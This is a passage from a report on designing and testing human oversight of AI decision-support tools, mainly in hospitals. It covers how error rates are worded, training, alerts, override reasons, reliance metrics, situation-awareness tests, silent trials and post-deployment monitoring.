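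The wording of an AI's error rate also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave participants in a medical task the same information about how often an AI's recommendations were wrong, but worded it differently. Emphasising the risk of error protected people from the AI's bias more than emphasising its accuracy did. A hospital could therefore write "wrong in 13 of 100 cases" instead of "87% accurate" at no financial cost, but staff who already reject too much good advice would probably reject more.

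*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users about a system's goals and limits before they start, and adding disclaimers and extra clicks at critical points. A disclaimer that never changes has the same weakness as the 80% statement, and people are likely to stop reading it.

### Practising on the system's mistakes

Training could teach people what a system's errors look like, as well as warn them that it makes errors. Radiologists who practise on real cases that the system got wrong might learn, for example, that it sometimes marks scars as tumours, and would then know when to look more closely.

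There is little direct evidence that letting people practise with an AI and see its errors helps. In Behzad and colleagues' study, everyone who had an AI first practised on ten cases, including two that it got wrong, so the study can't show what the practice contributed. People who scored well in practice also did better afterwards, but they may have been better at the task anyway. In the experiments on an invented disease, physicians saw the outcomes of 60 cases and still believed a worthless classification, so seeing evidence of error is not enough, and someone probably has to point out the pattern.

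Trainees see few errors if their training matches the program's real error rate. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases, a trainee who reviews 100 will see about five mistakes, perhaps each of a different kind. A trainer could include 40 mistakes instead, but would also need to tell trainees the true rate. Otherwise they might conclude that the program is wrong nearly half the time and reject too much of its output. A hospital also has to take staff off their normal work for the training, and may have to repeat it after each software update.

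Training probably works best alongside measures used at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which cognitive forcing improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common biases. That teaching was general, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about practice on one program's known faults.

### Fewer interruptions and better-placed information

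Measures that make people think use up attention, so it helps if the rest of the display demands less. An obvious first step is to interrupt people less often, but interruptions can be effective. *Interruptive clinical decision supports may be more sensitive for suicide screening* (Berdugo and Chan, 2025) summarises a randomised trial in which alerts that interrupted clinicians led to more in-person assessments of suicide risk than notices that did not interrupt them. More assessments do not necessarily mean better care, and the effect might fade if every program in the hospital interrupted clinicians in the same way.

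A hospital can reserve interruptions for the most urgent cases. In the earlier example, software raised 59 warnings about patients who might deteriorate, and nine were correct. Suppose it now interrupts a nurse only for the 15 patients at highest risk, six of whom will deteriorate, and puts the other 44 on a list. The share of interruptions with a correct warning rises from 15% to 40%, so nurses have more reason to respond. But the other three patients who will deteriorate now depend on someone reading the list.

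With detail on request, the screen shows the recommendation and perhaps one key reason, and the user can open the rest. This keeps the display short and spares experienced users from reading what they already know. But people open the details when they already have doubts, and the most harmful errors are often those that nobody doubts. A designer could address this by always showing the fact most likely to expose an error. In a dosing program, that might be the patient's weight, with the full calculation one click away.

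Important information should probably also sit beside what it describes. In the nuclear simulator studies, separate screens brought crews no benefit, which supports this principle but does not prove it. However, placing information this way crowds the main display, and a radiologist may miss a faint lesion under a mark.

### Support that changes with the situation

Adaptive automation changes how much help it gives. For example, a screening program might offer only marks when the queue is short, and also sort the exams by urgency when it grows. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of such systems, mostly in tasks such as supervising several drones or controlling a simulated plant.

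| Outcome | Average benefit (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Better task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Noticing and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Johnson gives all these figures as approximate. They also combine studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with no automation. People are likely to report less work when a machine takes over some of it, so the figures may overstate the benefit of making automation adaptive.

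The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the change. They were largest when systems responded to the person's state, such as signs of high workload, and smallest and least consistent when systems responded to poor performance. A system that takes over after a mistake can feel like a reprimand, and some people worried about losing control whenever they did poorly. Users did better when the system showed what it was doing and why, and let them take back control quickly.

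The main risk is that a person may not notice when the AI's role changes. If a program checks drug interactions only during busy periods, a doctor may assume in a quiet hour that it is still checking. The display therefore has to show how tasks are currently divided, which uses up some of the attention that the system was supposed to save. The hospital would also need a log of the changes to work out afterwards whose task a given check was. A simpler alternative is to let the person choose the level of help. Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more self-confident with this arrangement. Sending some cases to the AI alone saves more work than either approach, but no person looks at those cases.

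### A real power to say no

A button marked "reject" gives a person little power if nothing useful happens next. In the drone experiment described earlier, people could reject every action, but doing so could not save the drone, and they almost never did it. If rejecting a program's dose leaves a patient without medicine until a pharmacist calls back, a busy doctor will accept a dose she doubts. To make rejection a real option, the hospital has to let her enter another dose or pass the case to someone who can deal with it soon.

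*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that builds this power into the workflow. A language model writes medication instructions for patients, and automatic checks compare them with the prescription. If the dose or timing doesn't match, or the text is too hard for the patient to read, the instructions cannot go out until a reviewer approves them. The reviewer can also edit, reject or return them. Reviewers don't have to read everything, but if the checks miss an error, the instructions go out without review. The researchers have built the system but have not reported tests with users.

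Reviewers also need enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously, or concentrating on borderline grades.

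The participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other reviewers and the AI. The researchers connected these requests with SMART, a model of good work in which jobs are stimulating, let people build mastery, give them agency, connect them with others and make tolerable demands.

Seen this way, several measures for accountability are also features of a decent job. Real power to reject recommendations gives the reviewer agency, and enough time keeps the demands tolerable. If she later learns which of her rejections were right, she can build mastery. A reviewer who spends all day approving recommendations has none of these and may well stop paying attention. However, the workshops were small, and Faas and colleagues studied what people wanted, not how many errors they caught. A more satisfying job may improve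 oversight, but that remains to be tested.

### Recording what happened

If a decision goes wrong, the hospital needs to know what the person saw at the time. A log of only the final decision cannot show whether the program gave a warning, or whether it was on the screen. A useful record would include the software version, the data it used, the advice and reasons it displayed, the person's decision and how long they took. Jerry and colleagues also record which check triggered a review, which passage it concerned and who had to resolve it.

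Software can collect most of this without adding to anyone's work, but staff who know that a hospital times each decision may leave cases open to look careful, or agree with the program because agreement is easier to defend. The record can protect a doctor who had good grounds for her decision, but it can also help a lawyer show that she dismissed a warning. A hospital that wants an accurate record should decide beforehand who can see it and for what purpose.

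### The price of a compulsory reason

Written reasons supply information that automatic records lack. A log can show that a doctor overrode the program, but only she can explain that the patient had reacted badly to the drug before. Her reason also helps the developer find faults. However, requiring a reason for every override makes disagreeing with the program more work than agreeing with it.

Suppose a doctor has two options and a program recommends one. If she overrides it, she must write a reason, which takes *c* minutes. She thinks the advice has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong decision, whoever suggested it, will take her *L* minutes to deal with later. If she considers only her own time, she loses *pL* minutes on average by accepting and (1 − *p*)*L* + *c* by overriding, so overriding is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than ½ + *c*/(2*L*).

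| Time to write a reason | Later trouble from a wrong decision | She overrides if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 55% |
| 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 52% |

In the third row, she accepts advice that she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. The effect is largest when she will suffer little from the error, for example because another department will treat the patient. Most doctors care about more than their own time, so the real effect should be smaller, but the rule still makes them more likely to agree. The log would then contain fewer overrides, and a manager might conclude that the program had improved.

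The hospital could remove the imbalance by requiring a reason for every decision. If a doctor handles 100 recommendations and overrides 10, writing the reasons would take her 200 minutes instead of 20, and she would soon start pasting in the same sentence. A better option may be to ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not she agrees with the recommendation. This would also take about 20 minutes and would favour neither choice, but the hospital would get reasons for only about one override in ten.

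Another option is to let her select a reason from a short list with one click, with room to add a few words. As the last row shows, this nearly removes the imbalance. The record will be less informative, though, because some people will click the first item whatever their reason. The hospital could keep the longer written reason for especially dangerous overrides, such as ignoring a warning about a severe allergy, where it wants disagreeing to take a little more effort.

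None of the experiments described in this report tested compulsory override reasons directly. In the meal-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues, asking people for their own feedback made them more engaged but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The group was small, and the request was not limited to cases of disagreement. The argument therefore depends on the general finding that people respond to the effort a choice requires. Where staff reject too much good advice, a compulsory reason might instead improve their decisions on average, though they would also accept more bad advice.

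### The measures compared

In the table, "T" marks an effect that researchers have tested, even if the evidence is weak or they found no change. "I" marks an inference from the mechanism or from related research.

| Measure | Transparency | Cognitive load | Reliance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, wait for advice or ask for it | No change (I) | Seems more complex, but no more difficult (T) | Less wrong advice accepted; no overall gain (T) | Judging first records the person's own view (I) |
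| Questions about the AI's plan | Reveals assumptions (I) | No measurable change (T) | No clear gain over asking nothing (T) | Shows that a review took place (I) |
| Partial explanation | Less than a full explanation (I) | Less to read, more to work out (I) | Better than none, worse than full (T) | Little change (I) |
| Contrastive explanation | Shows why an alternative lost (I) | More to read (I) | Less overreliance in some studies (T) | Gives the person reasons to cite (I) |
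| Strengths and weaknesses | Shows where errors are likely (I) | Small addition (I) | More accurate decisions, but people follow misleading figures too (T) | Harder to plead ignorance (I) |
| Training with errors | Better knowledge of limits (I) | Takes time beforehand (I) | Fewer errors accepted, if people learn the pattern (I) | Harder to plead ignorance (I) |
| Fewer, targeted alerts | Hides weaker signals (I) | Fewer interruptions (I) | More response to each alert (I) | Someone must answer for the threshold (I) |
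| Detail on request | Depends on whether people look (I) | Less to read (I) | Unnoticed errors may pass (I) | Log can show what the person opened (I) |
| Information in the main display | Easier to find (I) | Less searching, more clutter (I) | Easier to compare advice with the case (I) | Clearer what the person could see (I) |
| Support that adapts | Worse unless changes are visible (I) | Lower (T) | Better performance on average (T) | Unclear who had the task without a log (I) |
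| Power and time to reject | No change (I) | More time per case, less pressure (I) | Makes it easier to act on doubts (I) | Fairer to hold the person responsible (I) |
| Record of what was shown and decided | Helps later review (I) | Little, if automatic (I) | May encourage safe agreement (I) | Stronger (I) |
| Reason for every override | Shows why people disagree (I) | More work to disagree (I) | More advice accepted, right and wrong (I) | Explains overrides but not agreement (I) |

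## How can a design be tested before and after it goes into use?

Many of the effects in that comparison are inferences, so a hospital that adopts one of these measures has to test whether it works on its own wards. The easiest method is to let staff try the system and ask whether they like, trust and understand it. But given the gap between trust and reliance, their answers are weak evidence about whether the system improves decisions.

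### Questionnaires and proxy tasks

Another shortcut is the proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making a decision with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both shortcuts with real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. It judged 18 of them correctly. For half the meals it justified its answer with pictures of four similar meals, and for the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

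In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people saw the AI's advice and reasons and judged the fat content themselves.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Deciding: trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Deciding: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

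People who made the decisions trusted the list of ingredients more, although they caught fewer errors with it. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the version that was worse for catching errors. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI's output equally well with both versions (64%).

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an AI's reasons to predict what it will do, but can make a decision without reading them. In a third study, 11 people talked through their decisions, and their preferences resembled those of the people who had predicted the AI. Talking may have made them think harder, so this common way of observing users may also change what they do. The third study was small, but the researchers repeated the two larger experiments and got the same main results.

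Asking people how much they rely on an AI works only slightly better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A tester therefore has to observe reliance, as with trust, rather than depend on what people report.

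### Measuring appropriate reliance

To observe reliance, researchers usually have people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Two shares summarise what people do when the advice differs from their first answer:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

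In the earlier example of 100 choices between two options, the person alone gets 80 right, the AI gets 87 right, and both get the same five wrong. They disagree in 23 cases. The AI is right in 15 of these and the person in eight. The table compares three invented groups, assuming that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| Result | Plain advice | Advice with a persuasive explanation | Always copying the AI |
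|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer (of 15) | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Kept their own right answer (of 8) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 38% | 0% |
| Right decisions in 100 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

All three groups are equally accurate, although the first rejected most of the wrong advice it could have recognised and the third rejected none. A tester who reported only relative AI reliance would conclude that the explanation helped.

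Real explanations can have this effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both differences were uncertain, with ranges from about 1% or less to about 25% or more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 38% of cases with explanations and 40% without, so there was no sign that they had become better at spotting errors.

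### What the reliance measures miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. "Overreliance" also has several definitions. In the plain-advice group above, people gave up a right answer for a wrong one in two cases. That is 25% of the eight cases where only the person was right, but 9% of all 23 disagreements. If overreliance means accepting any wrong advice, the five shared errors count too, and the figure is seven out of 13, or 54%. Readers can't compare overreliance between two studies unless they know which denominator each one used.

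Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. This is reasonable, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases, but it misses the harm an AI can do by confirming a person's mistake. For example, a doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis might have ordered another test if the AI had not agreed with her.

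Both measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, which encourages them to think before they agree. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step method at least once. If a hospital shows radiologists the marks as soon as they open an image, a two-step test will probably overestimate how well they resist false marks. A tester can check this by giving a second group the advice immediately and comparing the two groups' final accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

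The usual measures suit choices with a fixed right answer. For estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes as how far people shift towards the AI. If a doctor estimates a 50% chance of infection, hears 75% from the AI and moves to 60%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 25 points towards the AI, so the weight is 0.4. Researchers agree less on how to score a discharge letter from a language model, which may be partly right.

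### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

A designer can't tell from a low score what to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from following it in the wrong cases.

A careful person might be able to sort the 23 disagreements into two kinds: 15 cases in which the AI is right 13 times, and eight in which the person is right six times. By following the AI in the first kind and their own judgment in the second, they would make 91 right decisions in 100, four more than any of the groups achieved.

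The group given plain advice switched in 11 cases. If they had chosen the best 11 cases, they could have expected about 88 right decisions. They therefore lost about three points by switching too rarely and one by switching in the wrong cases. The group given a persuasive explanation switched in 17 cases, and the best 17 would have given 90 right decisions. They lost one point by switching too often and three by switching in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is might help the first group, while the second needs help recognising the AI's errors.

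The hard part is estimating how well a careful person could do. This example gives the two kinds of disagreement, but a real tester would have to find them in the data, which takes many cases.

### Pausing the task

A person can make the right decision without understanding the case, for example by copying good advice, so understanding has to be tested separately. In the usual test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask questions with verifiable answers. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, people in a flight simulator turned away from the instruments to answer 38 questions over six pauses.

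The questions should come from what the job requires. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a study of intensive care teams, experts identified the session's main goals, then wrote questions for each level of awareness. For a dosing program, a tester might ask which weight the program used (noticing), whether the patient's kidneys are working well enough for the dose (understanding), and what should happen to the next dose if the evening test result is worse (foreseeing).

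*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews of such methods. In one review, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Asking questions while the task continues did so in only 64%. These figures depend on the expected differences being real, and they may be too high if researchers left failed studies unpublished. The reviews also differ on whether SAGAT's pauses disturb people. Still, the evidence for SAGAT is better than the evidence for self-ratings, which seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

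A good test combines these questions with a measure of mental load, such as the NASA Task Load Index, and records users' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The table shows invented results for two versions of a program that chooses between two treatments and is wrong 5% of the time.

| Result | Detailed screen | Short screen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 55 | 40 |
| Questions answered correctly during pauses | 75% | 55% |
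| Right decisions when the advice was right | 90% | 97% |
| Right decisions when the advice was wrong | 50% | 20% |
| Right decisions overall | 88% | 93% |

The short screen does better on cognitive load and overall accuracy. In 1,000 cases, people using it reject about 29 right recommendations, compared with 95 for the detailed screen, but they accept 40 of the 50 wrong ones, compared with 25. The detailed screen is therefore safer only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. People using the short screen also know less about their patients, which would matter if the program stopped working.

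### The problem of rare errors

Accuracy on wrong advice is the most important figure in that table and the hardest to measure, because a precise estimate requires many cases in which the advice is wrong. An auditor would need a large test of oversight for the same reason. To estimate the share *p* of errors that people catch, within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² error cases. If *p* is one half and *d* is ten percentage points, that is 96 cases.

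| Aim | Error cases | Ordinary cases if the AI is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a catch rate of about 50% to within 10 points | 96 | 1,920 |
| Measure it to within 5 points | 384 | 7,680 |
| Have an 80% chance of telling a 60% catch rate from a 50% one | about 385 for each design | about 7,700 for each design |

At one case a minute, even the first aim takes 32 hours of work. The formula also assumes that each result is independent, but some people are more careful than others. If four radiologists judged 24 errors each, and results from the same radiologist had a correlation of 0.1, the 96 results would give only as much information as about 29 independent ones. The margin would be about 18 points instead of 10, so it is better to test many people on a few errors each.

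Planting errors in a test saves time, but people then meet errors more often than in ordinary work. Buçinca and colleagues made their AI wrong in six of 24 cases, whereas an AI with a 5% error rate would be wrong in about one. Frequent errors give people more reason to check the AI's advice, so a test with many planted errors will probably overestimate how many errors staff catch in ordinary work. It may also make people reject more good advice.

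Testers can give different groups different error rates, such as 5%, 15% and 25%, and see whether the catch rate changes. The 5% group still has to be large, but if the catch rate shows a clear trend across the groups, testers should not trust the figure from the 25% group. They can also let people see a long run of good advice before the first error. Where possible, the errors should be real mistakes by the program.

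### Students and short tasks

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers. About a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. Most observed people during a single short session, and few tracked how reliance changed with experience.

Designers can use such experiments to compare displays early and cheaply. The experiments can show whether people understand a rating, overlook a warning or accept an answer because it comes with reasons. If most students misread a chart in a quiet room, a hospital should fix the chart before asking busy doctors to use it.

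They are much weaker evidence about how often experts will catch errors. In the fat-content experiment, people without AI were right 46% of the time on yes-or-no questions, about as often as by guessing. They had little knowledge to help them reject bad advice. A specialist has much more, but may also be too sure of her own opinion and reject good advice, as the experienced tutors did. So a tester can't assume that experts will do better or worse than students.

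An hour-long session also can't show how a specialist changes after six months of good advice from the program. She may learn its weaknesses, stop checking its advice or get out of practice. A small study with experts can at least show whether an effect found in students has the same direction in experts, but only repeated measurements at work can show slow changes.

### Running the program silently

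A hospital can first run the program on its own patients and hide the output from staff. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this kind of silent trial as testing in the intended setting without affecting patients' care or the hospital's operations.

A silent trial can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. In earlier tests, its AUC was 0.90, which means that it ranked a child with a blockage above one without in 90% of pairs. In the silent trial, its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, so doctors would have received worthless predictions if the hospital had put the model straight into use. The children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images all differed from those in the earlier data. After the developers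 corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

A silent trial is also a chance to look for weaknesses. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking for bias between groups of patients and trying difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see any output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that used the results of a silent trial to choose the settings for chest X-ray software.

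Hiding the output removes any risk of automation bias, but it also means the trial can't show how staff will respond to the advice. The trial can show how much the advice could help them, because the hospital has the program's answer and the doctor's unaided decision for the same patients. Once the hospital knows the correct answers, it can count the cases where only the program or only the doctor was right. If the doctors already catch everything the program catches, no display will help the program improve their accuracy. The trial also supplies real errors for the next round of simulator tests.

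Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found wide variation in how such trials are run and no clear guidelines.

### Introducing it in stages

A program that passes can go to a few teams first. If the hospital switches the advice on for randomly chosen patients or days, it can compare decisions made with and without the advice under the same conditions. The hospital should decide beforehand what result would make it stop, because staff and managers who have invested in a system can easily explain away a bad month.

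| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How people handle right and wrong advice | How they behave after months of use |
| Silent trial | How the program does on local patients, and whose errors overlap | How staff respond to the advice |
| Use by a few teams | Whether decisions improve in real work | Rare harms and slow changes |
| Wider use with monitoring | Changes in habits, patients or software | What would have happened without the program |

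The tests need not follow a strict order. A hospital that finds an unexpected kind of error on the wards should go back to the simulator to see whether a different display exposes it.

### What to record afterwards

The number of overrides means little until someone checks whether the overrides were right. Suppose a system recommends one of two options in each of 1,000 cases, and staff override it in 100. If a later review finds that 40 of the overrides were right and 60 were wrong, they did more harm than good, assuming all errors are equally serious.

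The hospital also needs to check some of the advice that staff accepted, or it won't know what they missed. If it reviews a random 90 of the other 900 cases and finds three errors, it can estimate that staff accepted about 30 wrong recommendations. They would then have caught 40 of 70 errors, or 57%. That estimate is rough, because finding three errors in 90 cases is consistent with a total of about six to 85 in the full 900. A larger sample, or several months of small ones, would narrow the range.

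Time per case helps interpret these figures. If staff become faster and still catch the same share of errors, they have probably learned to work with the program, but if they catch a smaller share, they may have stopped checking. The hospital should compare cases of similar difficulty, since a month of easy cases would also lower the average time. Occasional sessions without the program can show whether staff are losing skills they need when it fails.

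A software update can make some of this evidence out of date. Before switching, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and look at the answers that changed. Suppose the new version corrects five old errors in every 100 cases but makes three new ones. Its accuracy is two percentage points higher, but staff who have learned where the old version fails don't yet know about the new errors. Staff should see examples of these errors before the switch.

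Somebody also has to read the logs and have the authority to withdraw the program. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of what happens to medical AI after its introduction, found many papers that call for clear ownership, feedback channels and a procedure for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do any of this.
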